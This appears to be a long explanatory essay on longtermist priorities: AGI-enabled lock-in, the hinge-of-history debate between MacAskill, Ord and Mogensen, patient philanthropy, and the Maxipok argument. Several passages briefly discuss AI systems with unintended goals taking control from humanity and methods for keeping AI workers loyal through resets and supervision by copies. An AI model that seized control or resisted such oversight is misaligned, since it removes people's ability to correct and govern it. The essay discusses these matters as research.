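Extinction is the usual example of an effect that lasts. Another may be lock-in, an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power become effectively permanent. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as an event before which it is notably uncertain how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and after which far fewer outcomes have any real chance. Human extinction counts as lock-in under this definition.

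Finnveden and his colleagues argue that the short lives of past regimes, such as the twelve years of Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", are a poor guide to the future because advanced AI could remove what has made regimes unstable: invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies and internal rebellion. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and describe how an institution could use it to pursue a goal for millions of years.

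The institution first has to preserve the goal. Laws and scriptures leave out most of what their writers thought, so later readers disagree about how to apply them. An institution could instead store an entire AI mind, trained to understand the goal in great detail, and consult it about cases nobody foresaw. The stored mind need not decay, because comparing digital copies can reveal and correct errors. If each of three copies of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted, a majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, or about 0.001% with five copies. More efficient error-correction methods exist. Keeping copies in many places would also protect the mind against local disasters.

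The institution also needs staff who stay loyal to its goal. AI workers have to learn about a changing world, and what they learn might shift their values. To prevent this, the institution could regularly reset workers to an earlier, tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put difficult questions to several fresh copies of the original mind. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares consulting these copies to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

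Finally, the institution has to survive attacks and accidents. Finnveden and his colleagues assume it already has unchallenged military and economic power. It would no longer need human soldiers or officials who might turn against it, and it could afford to watch everyone. In 2022, computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and they expect the price to fall substantially. An AI civilisation could also run on nuclear power through the years of darkness that might follow a supervolcanic eruption or an asteroid strike.

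MacAskill adds mechanisms that don't require a single dominant institution. Leaders might live indefinitely, as digital minds or through medicine that stops ageing. Governments could design the new beings who make up most of the future population to approve of the existing order, so a dictator would not need to watch them. People could alter their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever reaches them first might keep them forever.

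Immortality looks like the weakest of these on present evidence. Finnveden and his colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing, since most lose power for other reasons first. But the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union, so ageing may matter more for a regime's ideology than for how long it lasts.

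Lock-in could happen in stages. A government able to hold power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment might therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. He thinks the founders of the United States may already have achieved something like it, if their country goes on to lead the development of superintelligence and then builds AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles.

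### What could undo lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* mostly addresses whether a society could be kept stable for very long periods, and says little about how likely anyone is to do it. It presents the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption as solid, but expresses less confidence about keeping AI systems loyal. Its most confident claim is that stability is possible for millions of years on Earth, because a regime could achieve it by stopping economic, technological and even philosophical progress. Over trillions of years, the main threat is an encounter with an alien civilisation, and usable energy would eventually run out. Setting aliens aside, the paper concludes that a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible.

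Nearer dangers could prevent lock-in from starting. Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system a chosen goal reliably. Finnveden and his colleagues think a sufficiently patient institution could solve this problem, since it would need only human-level AI and could spend heavily on testing. If developers deploy advanced systems without solving it, AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up ruling, and their rule might be just as permanent. Finnveden and his colleagues are also unsure about computer security, because a sufficiently centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack. Rivalry between several powers could keep values changing, and many people might refuse to create an institution they could not later change.

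Lock-in would also matter less if people and AI systems who reflected for long enough would agree about what is good, because early choices would then affect only societies that refused to reflect. A future could also be permanent without anyone being able to predict whether it would be better than the alternatives. MacAskill therefore looks for effects that might easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the future's expected value. For example, a world dominated by the United States might differ forever from one dominated by China, but this can guide a donor only if there is some reason to think one of them would be better.

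He estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how valuable the future will be. He expects most of that to come from events other than extinction or AI takeover. He gives no calculation for the figure, and it relies heavily on his expectation that human-level AI will arrive within a few decades and rapidly lead to many new technologies. The figure is best read as showing how seriously he takes the mechanisms.

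MacAskill also uses these mechanisms to argue against the idea that only extinction has predictable long-run effects. If humans die out but most other mammals survive, he thinks it more likely than not that another species will eventually build a civilisation. If none does, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens will settle our part of the universe. Someone who expected those civilisations to be as good as ours might value preventing extinction 75% less. That reduction matters little when the numbers at stake are astronomical, but the argument matters more for AI risk. AI systems that took control from humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so preventing a takeover mainly changes who runs the future, and it helps the long run only if human control would be better. Anyone who judges that it would be has already accepted that effects other than extinction can last and that their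 value can be predicted. They therefore have less reason to dismiss other ways of improving the future, which "Whether the future is either worthless or near-perfect" covers.

Lock-in also shortens the time an effect has to survive on its own. Suppose a campaign changes public values, and each year there is a 1% chance that the change is wiped out. After a million years it would almost certainly be gone. But if values become permanent in 30 years, the change has about a 74% chance of surviving until then, and it might then last as long as civilisation does. If lock-in is 300 years away, the chance of surviving until then is about 5%. An early lock-in would therefore make present work much more valuable for the far future, while a late one would leave most of the influence to people not yet born.

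## Whether this is the most influential time

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". In 1984 he had already called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and in a 2015 talk he suggested that this might be the most critical period in the history of the universe. If there are no other intelligent beings, only humanity can start a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and humanity might destroy itself first. Parfit hardly argued for the claim. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) found that Parfit gave only one argument, which was that people will be safer from asteroids and other disasters once they have spread beyond Earth.

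Donors need a more exact claim, because they can also save their money and wait for a better opportunity. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) therefore defined the most influential time as the one when you would most want to give an extra unit of resources to an altruist who cares about the long-run future, on condition that she spends it directly rather than investing it. If you would rather give it to an altruist living in 1800 than to one living in 1900, then 1800 is the more influential time. The hinge-of-history claim is that we live at the most influential time ever.

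A time can be momentous without being influential in this sense. The 20th century may have mattered more than the 17th, but the 17th had about a fifth as many people, so one extra altruist might have made more difference then. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer might have been able to change all of human history, but she had no way of knowing this, so she could not have put extra resources to good use.

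### The odds against any one century

MacAskill's main argument is that, before considering any specific evidence, this century is very unlikely to be the most influential. If civilisation lasts *n* centuries and we know nothing else about them, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1 in *n*. In 2019 he imagined a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, which gives an average of a million centuries and a prior probability of about one in a million. Considering only the first tenth of that history would raise the prior to 1 in 100,000.

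Evidence can overcome a low prior, but it has to be strong. We update the odds of a claim by multiplying them by a ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Moving from one in a million to 10% means moving the odds from 1:999,999 to 1:9, which requires a ratio of about 111,000. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a ratio of around 3, and statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive.

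MacAskill thinks the arguments that we live at the hinge justify a ratio of at most 100. People living at the hinge would surely see signs of it, but people have also seen such signs at other times, including during the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. If one ordinary century in a hundred looks like the hinge to those living in it, the ratio is 100.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that the prior was wrong. Extinction and lock-in can happen only once, so if either happens early, later centuries have no chance to be decisive. A sensible prior should therefore favour early centuries. Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in *n* periods a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening in the next one. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000.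 Ord thinks it makes more sense to count people than centuries. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%. He slightly prefers a variant of the rule that halves both figures.

| Prior | Basis | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Probability after a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | MacAskill, all centuries equally likely | 111,000 | 0.01% |
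| 1 in 100,000 | MacAskill, first tenth of history only | 11,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | Ord, counting centuries | 222 | 5% |
| 1 in 20 | Ord, counting people | 2 | 84% |

Two people with the same evidence disagree about whether this is the most influential time: one is almost certain that it is not, and the other is fairly confident that it is. In 2019 MacAskill put the probability that it is between 0.1% and 1%, an estimate he said felt "very made-up and very unstable".

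MacAskill objected that the result of Ord's rule depends on whether we start counting at the origin of our species, the first cities or the industrial revolution. Under the rule, the first person who ever lived would also have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. And if exactly three people ever lived, their chances of being the most influential would add up to only three quarters, although one of them must be. Ord answered that he would use the rule only for events that prevent later ones, or where nobody knows how many people will follow. He also objected that MacAskill's prior would make extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible, even after considering the evidence.

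Ord and MacAskill disagree partly because their priors describe different things. Ord's is the chance that a decisive event happens this century, while MacAskill's is the chance that people now are the best placed to influence the future. A decisive event might be coming that nobody can affect, or that people closer to it could affect far more. But this difference doesn't justify a prior of one in a million. If a decisive event has a 5% chance of happening this century, and there is only a one-in-five chance that people now are the best placed to influence it, the prior for MacAskill's claim is still 1%, ten thousand times his figure.

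Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill addresses a different question from Parfit's. Parfit's point was that humanity's survival is in doubt. In his 2022 chapter, MacAskill asks whether we are among the most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. Anyone who knew this to be true would know that humanity survives, and would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

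Mogensen therefore assumes only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, and finds that the prior is then much higher. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, of 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is the last, a person's chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is 1 in 7,700, so the overall chance is at least 1 in 77,000. MacAskill had assumed a trillion trillion future people and got 1 in a million trillion. The difference arises because the right prior is the average of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of future people in millions. A small chance that *N* is low can dominate that average, making it far larger than 1 divided by the average of *N*.

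This correction helps people who think extinction is likely more than it helps those who expect humanity to survive. Ord estimates that humanity has a five-in-six chance of getting through this century. If the danger then passes and a vast future follows, people alive today will have been among the most influential of an astronomical number. So someone who believes in a time of perils and expects humanity to survive it still has to accept the claim that MacAskill finds so improbable.

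Other critics have replied that most of the improbability comes from how early we live, whether or not early people have much influence. If trillions of trillions of people are still to come, being among the first hundred billion or so is already an extraordinary coincidence. These critics suppose that about a tenth of those first hundred billion are alive today, so also living in the most influential century makes our position only ten times more improbable. Anyone who expects a long future has already accepted the larger coincidence of living so early. MacAskill agrees that living early is a reason to think we have more influence, but he treats it as evidence to weigh, not as part of the prior.

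### Suspicion of a flattering conclusion

MacAskill also thinks the claim is suspicious in a way that most improbable claims are not. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but nobody who sees one doubts that the pack was shuffled. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, we suspect that it wasn't. Similarly, if an argument concludes that we are the most influential people ever, a mistake in the argument may be a better explanation than the conclusion being true.

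MacAskill gives several reasons to expect mistakes in judging how influential the present is. Current events are more vivid than future technologies and institutions, which are unknown. Li Si, an adviser in ancient China, urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People who want more done about extinction have a motive to believe that the danger is great, and MacAskill includes himself among them. People have also overestimated the dangers of new technologies, including trains and bicycles, although he admits that these are only anecdotes.

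MacAskill's 2019 post also suggests that our descendants might run many simulations of the most influential period in history, so people who seem to live in that period should take more seriously the idea that they are in a simulation. If they are, their future would probably be short, and preventing extinction would matter less. MacAskill was reluctant to put much weight on this, and preferred the more ordinary explanation that some of the arguments that we live in such a period are weak.

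Suspicion of the claim that this is the most influential time is a good reason to check the arguments for it carefully, but not to reject them unchecked. Some people really did live at turning points, and a rule of dismissing all such evidence would have led them to the wrong conclusion. How much suspicion is reasonable also depends on the prior probability given to the claim. Someone who starts at one in a million should almost always conclude that the argument contains a mistake, but someone who starts at 5% has much less reason to.

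### The trend of growing knowledge

MacAskill's other main argument, which does not depend on a prior, is that people have become more influential over time, mainly because they have learned more. He expects this to continue. An educated European in 1600 might have believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. That person knew nothing about most existential risks, could have done nothing about them, and probably thought slavery was natural. Most longtermists would rather that person had passed their money on to us. Even in 1970, nobody had described nuclear winter, and philosophers had barely begun to study the ethics of creating people.

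People today also have large gaps in their knowledge. MacAskill's examples include how to forecast more than a few years ahead, how well civilisation would recover from a collapse, and how to act on tiny probabilities of enormous value. If later generations fill such gaps, they will use each dollar better. In his example, if we have a 60% chance of choosing the right project and our successors will have an 80% chance, it is worth giving up as much as a fifth of the project's potential value to let them choose.

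This argument is weaker for people who doubt that values improve. As MacAskill points out, Victorians who wanted to promote Victorian values would not have wanted to leave their money to us.

Mogensen sees more basic problems with how MacAskill defines influence. Earlier people shape the opportunities, abilities and goals of later ones, so it is odd to say that later people have more influence. MacAskill can say so only because his definition excludes whatever people achieve by investing, which for him includes recruiting more altruists. But he also treats the founding of lasting religious institutions as a possible example of great direct influence in the past, so Mogensen can't tell how he separates direct influence from investing. If investing means using resources for the sake of distant benefits, then all longtermist work is investing, including AI safety research, and longtermists have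 no choice to make between spending and investing.

The trend is also the wrong comparison for a donor deciding whether to spend or save. MacAskill compares the value of spending in 1600 with its value now, but a donor has to compare spending now with investing now. Mogensen considers a case in which the value of investing has risen exactly as fast as the value of spending. Spending would then be far more valuable now than in 1600, but donors would still have no reason to prefer saving today.

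Influence can keep growing with knowledge only while people can still change the future. If a lock-in happens in 2060, people in 2100 may be able to change much less than we can, even if they know much more. The trend is therefore good evidence that 2030 will be a better time to act than 1930 was, but it doesn't show whether an event that would end it is coming.

### Growth, AI and the "most important century"

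Some facts about the present seem unusual, and MacAskill accepts that they should raise our estimate of its influence. Humanity lives on one planet, where anyone can communicate with almost anyone else instantly, and a given amount of resources is a larger share of the total than it would be if civilisation became enormous. Economic growth is an even stronger reason to raise the estimate. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. So growth at anything like the present rate must be a brief phase, and critical technologies are more likely to appear when technology is changing quickly.

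MacAskill reasons that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, we should give at least a 10% chance to its falling within this 10,000-year stretch. That is up from one in a million, but spread evenly over a hundred centuries, it gives each century only 0.1%. Humanity might also stay on Earth for thousands of years, in which case people in 2500 would share many of our advantages. Rapid change also makes it harder to plan far ahead, as longtermists try to do.

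Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, argues in *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes that AI sets this century apart. For most of history, more resources fed more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources, so growth sped up. This loop broke about two hundred years ago, when richer societies stopped turning extra resources into extra people. AI that could do the work of scientists and engineers would restore it, because more resources could be used to build more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Standard economic models imply that growth would then become explosive. Karnofsky judged such AI more likely than not this century, and thought it could soon lead to a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy.

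He also answers the objection that all this sounds too wild. Even if humanity doesn't start to settle the galaxy for another 100,000 years, we still live in the tiny fraction of the galaxy's history in which it goes from almost lifeless to largely populated. A later start would make our position less strange, but it would still be unusual.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the conclusion is strange, but it leaves open whether this century is the decisive one. To show that it is, Karnofsky relies on his AI forecast and his argument about lock-in. In a later post on Cold Takes, he admits that his main discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. The work by Finnveden and his colleagues, described in the previous section, has since filled part of that gap.

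A century can also be important without being influential in MacAskill's sense. Karnofsky says that people alive now can affect huge numbers of future people if they understand the situation well enough to find helpful actions, which he calls a big "if". Many actions could make things better or worse, and it is hard to tell which. He therefore asks readers to take steps that look good on almost any view, and otherwise to prepare to act later. Much of that advice would suit a donor who thinks the best opportunities are still to come.

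### What MacAskill has said since

MacAskill has moved a long way towards Karnofsky's position. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted two ways of forecasting. The first, which he had used in his work on the hinge of history, is to assume that the present is not special and that broad trends will continue. The second is to reason from the mechanisms that drive change, even when they imply that the broad trends must break. After several years of informally comparing the two, he thought the second had better predicted the spread of Covid-19, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI.

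He also thought the evidence about AI had become much stronger, because AI systems were doing well on tests of machine learning research, the skill they would need to speed up their own development. And he argued that the next five to ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. An unusual amount of the progress towards human-level AI should therefore happen during that growth.

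His later work follows from this change of view. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a period in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, and lists ways of locking in values among its great challenges. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about the value of the future, far more than a typical century out of a million could settle. Most of the 2026 papers on Forethought's list of his work are about advanced AI, including how an international project might develop it and how to govern the rapid progress that could follow.

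His reasons for changing his mind support some parts of the hinge claim more than others. The successful forecasts he mentions looked only a few years ahead, and he picked them informally. They are evidence for taking seriously the people who expect AI to advance quickly, but they don't show whether anyone can steer the distant future. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, do not share many of his views. The one-third estimate leaves two thirds of the uncertainty to be settled later. If that remainder is spread over many centuries, this century could still be the most influential, but if most of it falls in a single later century, that one might offer better opportunities.

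### Which claim each priority needs

The debate often runs together three claims:

- Now is the most influential time ever.
- Now is influential enough that spending beats saving.
- The influence people have now runs mainly through AI.

The case for AI safety can hold even if the present is not the most influential time ever. Donors today cannot give money to people in the past, so it makes no difference to them whether the founders of the world's religions had more influence. A more influential time a million years from now matters only if their money could reach it. MacAskill therefore also considers a restricted version of the claim, that we are among the most influential people of the next thousand years. He finds this more plausible but still unlikely, since most of the arguments for our influence would apply equally to people a century or two from now.

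Even if this were the most influential time ever, that alone would not justify spending now. MacAskill's definition compares one unit of resources at each time, but a donor who saves can turn one unit into many. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the present were ten times as influential as the year 2226, a dollar invested now and spent in 2226 would still do more good than a dollar spent today, provided the fund survived and the returns on spending did not diminish too much.

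The claim that spending beats saving is the one that matters most for the choice between causes:

| Priority | Must now be the most influential time ever? | Must spending now beat saving? | Must influence run mainly through AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety work now | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preventing pandemics or nuclear war now, for the long run | No | Yes | No |
| A fund for future altruists | No | No, saving must be better | No |
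| Bednets or cage-free campaigns, for their near-term benefits | No | Yes, in near-term benefits | No |

In 2019 MacAskill suggested that even a 0.1% chance that we live at the most influential time in history might justify spending significant resources on the work that would be best if we did, because the stakes are so large. This reasoning can favor AI safety over bednets, but not over a long-term fund, which also has a small chance of an astronomically large benefit. To choose between AI safety and the fund, a donor has to estimate how influential the present is.

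The claim about AI needs its own evidence. Karnofsky's growth argument supports it directly, but living on a single planet would make the present influential even if AI were an ordinary technology. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away. A longtermist who expects AI to play a smaller role might find more to do about pandemics or nuclear war.

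### Saving for a better moment

If saving is better than spending now, the natural strategy is patient philanthropy, which means investing money so that people who share the donor's aims can spend it when it will do more good. MacAskill bases his account of this on a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good a donor does at any time depends on how much they spend, how quickly the returns on spending diminish, and how influential that time is. The model also discounts later spending for the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in. Because returns diminish, it can be better to spread spending over several periods than to save everything for the best one.

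Long-lived funds also face risks of their own. A government might seize the money, or later trustees might lose interest in its purpose. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that the fund fails, or that a catastrophe or lock-in leaves it with nothing useful to do. After 200 years at a 5% return, each dollar has this expected size:

| Yearly chance of losing everything | Expected value of $1 after 200 years |
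|---|---|
| 0% | $17,000 |
| 1% | $2,300 |
| 3% | $39 |
| 5% | $0.61 |

Growth in other people's wealth may matter too. If influence depends on a fund's share of the world economy, and returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, the fund's share grows only about sevenfold in 200 years. A 1% yearly chance of losing everything would, on average, cancel that gain. Whether to measure the fund by its absolute size or its share depends on what the money is for. Winning an election or competing for land will probably cost more in a richer world, but a medicine may not.

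MacAskill imagines several moments when a fund might be especially useful, including the writing of a constitution for a world government and the first settlement of other star systems. If governments sold the rights to those star systems, as Russia sold Alaska to the United States, and most buyers cared little about benefits thousands of years away, longtermists might be able to buy enormous influence cheaply.

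A patient donor can invest in people and knowledge as well as in shares. Persuading others to care about the long-run future increases the number of people who can act at a more influential time, and research in the social sciences and moral philosophy should help them choose better.

The case for patient philanthropy also implies that people living now are special. If donors today can multiply their influence thousands of times by saving, they have an extraordinary opportunity that most later people will not have. MacAskill's definition excludes this opportunity by counting only direct spending, but anyone who rejects the claim that we live at the hinge of history because it makes us too special should be suspicious of this opportunity too.

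How long to wait also depends on when influence might end. A donor who expects AI to settle much of the future within a few decades cannot plan to give in 2226. Money invested at 5% a year grows by a factor of about 2.7 over 20 years. If a donor would have as much influence per dollar then as now, provided the opportunity still exists, saving is worse than spending now when the chance of losing the opportunity in those 20 years is above about 62%. That threshold is lower if early safety research makes later research more productive, and higher if researchers will soon know much more about which problems to work on.

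## Whether the future is either worthless or near-perfect

A donor who decides to spend now for the sake of the long-run future still has to choose what to aim for. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which says that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If the rule works, longtermists can rank projects by their effect on the probability of existential catastrophe and ignore their other effects on the future.

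Maxipok makes sense if there are only two kinds of future. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to one very high value, and no action can produce much in between. The paper accepts strong longtermism but rejects both Dichotomy and Maxipok.

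### Existential impact and trajectory impact

Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth about nothing, the expected value of the future is P × K. Now compare an action x with a baseline b, in which the donor wastes the money. The action adds

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, the part of its value that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, the part that comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe occurs. According to Maxipok, people should consider only existential impact.

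The paper illustrates the danger of this with an imagined world government. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance this century that they will. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase control over citizens, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If K_b is 100, then K_x is 95, P_b is 0.99 and P_x is 1:

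- existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- trajectory impact = 1 × (95 − 100) = −5

Someone following maxipok would choose the world government, even though it lowers the value of the future by 4 overall. The world government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

The example depends on the damage being permanent. If the government fell after a thousandth of civilisation's lifetime, the trajectory impact would shrink to −0.005 and Maxipok would give the right answer. A defender of Maxipok could also say that no real choice looks like this, because surviving civilisations end up about equally good whatever governments they start with. This reply relies on Dichotomy, which the example can't refute because it only shows how Maxipok can fail if Dichotomy is false.

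Dichotomy doesn't quite imply Maxipok either. The paper adds two assumptions that it treats as fairly innocuous. The first is that people can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe, and the second is that good futures differ very little in value compared with the gap between good and worthless ones. The size of the change in probability matters a lot. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety work raises the probability of survival by 1 in 100,000, which is worth 0.001 if K is 100. Suppose that all good futures are worth between 99 and 100. A project that raised the value of a good future from 99 to 99.01 would still do about ten times as much good as the safety work. So Maxipok also requires such improvements to be very hard to make.

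### Would good societies converge?

Bostrom defends Dichotomy by arguing that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. A society that had reached 1% of the possible value might go on to reach 90%, because its members would keep learning and correcting their mistakes. Longtermists would then only have to get civilisation past the threshold where it is good enough to improve in this way.

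An economic argument suggests that even fairly selfish people might end up devoting most of their wealth to moral goals. As people get richer, an extra dollar spent on themselves adds less and less to their satisfaction, while an extra dollar spent on moral goals might keep nearly all its appeal. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln(x) + y ÷ 1,000,000, where x is the number of dollars she spends on herself and y is the number she spends on moral goals. She spends her first million on herself and every later dollar on moral goals. With $100,000 she spends nothing on moral goals, but with $1 trillion she spends 99.9999% of it on them. If people in the future are extremely rich, even faint moral concern could lead them to use most of their resources this way.

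But some selfish desires don't fade with wealth. People might want to live as long as possible or collect as many star systems as they can. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive would stop wanting more once they were, but if many people want this, they will compete for resources without end. Moral goals can also be mistaken. A civilisation might spend its wealth on endless temples to its god. So the economic argument gives some reason to expect that future wealth will serve ideals, but much less reason to expect that those ideals will be right.

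*Beyond Existential Risk* also considers an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. He might learn what is good and not care, or he might avoid learning it to protect the goals he already has. The value of his society could then fall almost anywhere, depending on what he happened to want. Dictatorship is an extreme case, but less powerful people can also ignore moral arguments, or be stuck with decisions that earlier generations made.

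### Does value have a ceiling?

Another defence is that a near-best future may be fairly easy to achieve because value has an upper limit. This limit would explain why many people refuse to risk the common-sense utopia described in "How large the stakes are said to be" for a chance at something even better. For example, suppose value is tanh(w), which rises with total well-being w and levels off at 1. A civilisation with w = 2 reaches 96% of the maximum, and one with ten times as much well-being adds less than 4%. Most civilisations that survived and grew would then be about equally good.

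This supports Maxipok only if the ceiling is low enough that most surviving civilisations get near it, but high enough that we are not near it now. If we were already near it, survival would add little value and the case for strong longtermism would fail.

Oddly, a ceiling would also make the good an action does depend on how much well-being exists elsewhere, including in ancient Egypt and on distant planets. If there are many alien civilisations, human actions can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range even a curve that levels off is almost a straight line. Someone who believed in the ceiling would then make nearly the same choices as someone who didn't.

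The paper's main objection is about bad futures. Imagine one in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Making it ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, and there is no obvious point at which adding more suffering stops mattering. On this view, a gamble between the tenfold version and a painless end to civilisation would beat the original only if the chance of a painless end were above 90%. (The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10%, which seems to have the two probabilities the wrong way round.)

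If there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad, possible futures don't fall into two groups, because the bad ones can vary enormously. Survival might even have negative expected value. Civilisation could reach roughly 10²² star systems, and if a utopia in one system is already close to the upper limit, even a chance of about 1 in 10²² that someone fills all of them with suffering would outweigh the good. That would favour doing the opposite of Maxipok.

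Someone who believes that value has a ceiling could reply that it has a floor too. A common reason for accepting a ceiling is to stop tiny probabilities of enormous value from dominating every decision, and tiny probabilities of enormous suffering can dominate decisions in the same way. The reply is consistent, but it implies that beyond some point, making a hell ten times larger makes it hardly any worse, which few people will find easier to believe than the claim that Maxipok is useful.

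### If the best is far better than the rest

The third defence is that, although value can keep growing, one way of using resources is vastly better than nearly all the others people are likely to choose. The paper calls the hypothetical product of this best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that makes it would have an enormously valuable future, and any other civilisation's future would be worth close to nothing by comparison.

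The paper's test of the idea is whether the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times as good, per unit of resources, as the average of the other likely uses with positive value. It counts only likely uses because valorium should be compared with the things future people will probably choose to make. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but we can't infer from this that people will probably make worthless things. Almost every possible arrangement of matter also fails to be a car, and people still make cars.

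The evidence is limited and comes mostly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures in similar terms. In a preliminary survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasant feelings do too. Most people would also probably prefer a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. That suggests they don't believe the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have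 had.

All these judgements come from people whose brains evolved for survival rather than happiness. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a minute but can never gain as much that quickly, which may explain why intense pain is so much easier to produce than intense joy. Artificial minds might not share that limit. The paper leaves open whether valorium would be a thousand times better, which seems right given how little evidence there is.

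Some longtermists instead argue from technology that the future is nearly binary. A civilisation with mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, and an efficient way of making one thing would produce very little of anything else. So unless people deliberately optimise for what is good, they will get almost none of it. Civilisations that do optimise for it will probably discover much the same technology and the same ethics as each other, and achieve much the same value. On this view, there is a substantial chance of reaching at least 99% of the best possible value, a substantial chance of ending within one percentage point of zero, and little chance of anything else.

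This is a better argument for Dichotomy than the stories about ecstasy, because it doesn't require any particular theory of well-being. But it changes what Maxipok implies. A free, peaceful and happy civilisation that never looked for the best use of its resources would count as worthless, along with extinction. To avoid existential catastrophe, people would have to ensure that whoever controls the future has the right values and acts on them. So even if the future is binary, it may be a mistake to focus only on extinction and AI takeover.

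### Divided resources and divided opinions

The argument from technology also assumes that whoever controls the future will pursue one goal. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that several groups might divide space between them. A single person might also split a fortune between a moral cause and private pleasures. If people who make valorium control 30% of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible. Raising the valorium-makers' share to 31% would make the future about 3% better without preventing any catastrophe.

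Those who expect the future to be either worthless or near-perfect usually argue that one power will control everything, or that the powerful will all come to agree. If star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, as some researchers expect, lasting division seems at least as plausible.

The paper's other general objection is that we are uncertain which theory of the future's value is right. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a theory on which the future is worth either 0 or 100, and a 50% chance to a theory on which every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. They should think there is a 40% chance that the future is worth between 10 and 90.

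A distribution can be closer to or further from having two peaks. Ord has guessed that humanity has about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and achieving something close to the best future open to it. Suppose, then, that the average future is worth 50% of the best, and that no future has negative value. Very different distributions have that average. The four below are beta distributions, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, each with its two parameters equal.

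| Parameters | Chance of less than 10% of the best | Chance of 10–90% | Chance of more than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20.5% | 59% | 20.5% |
| 0.1 | 40.6% | 18.7% | 40.6% |
| 0.01 (nearly binary) | 48.9% | 2.2% | 48.9% |

In the bottom row, almost the only way to improve the average is to move probability from one peak to the other, so Maxipok works well. In the top row, a project that turns a future worth 40% into one worth 60% is just as good as one that turns 0% into 20%, and any line between catastrophes and OK outcomes would be arbitrary.

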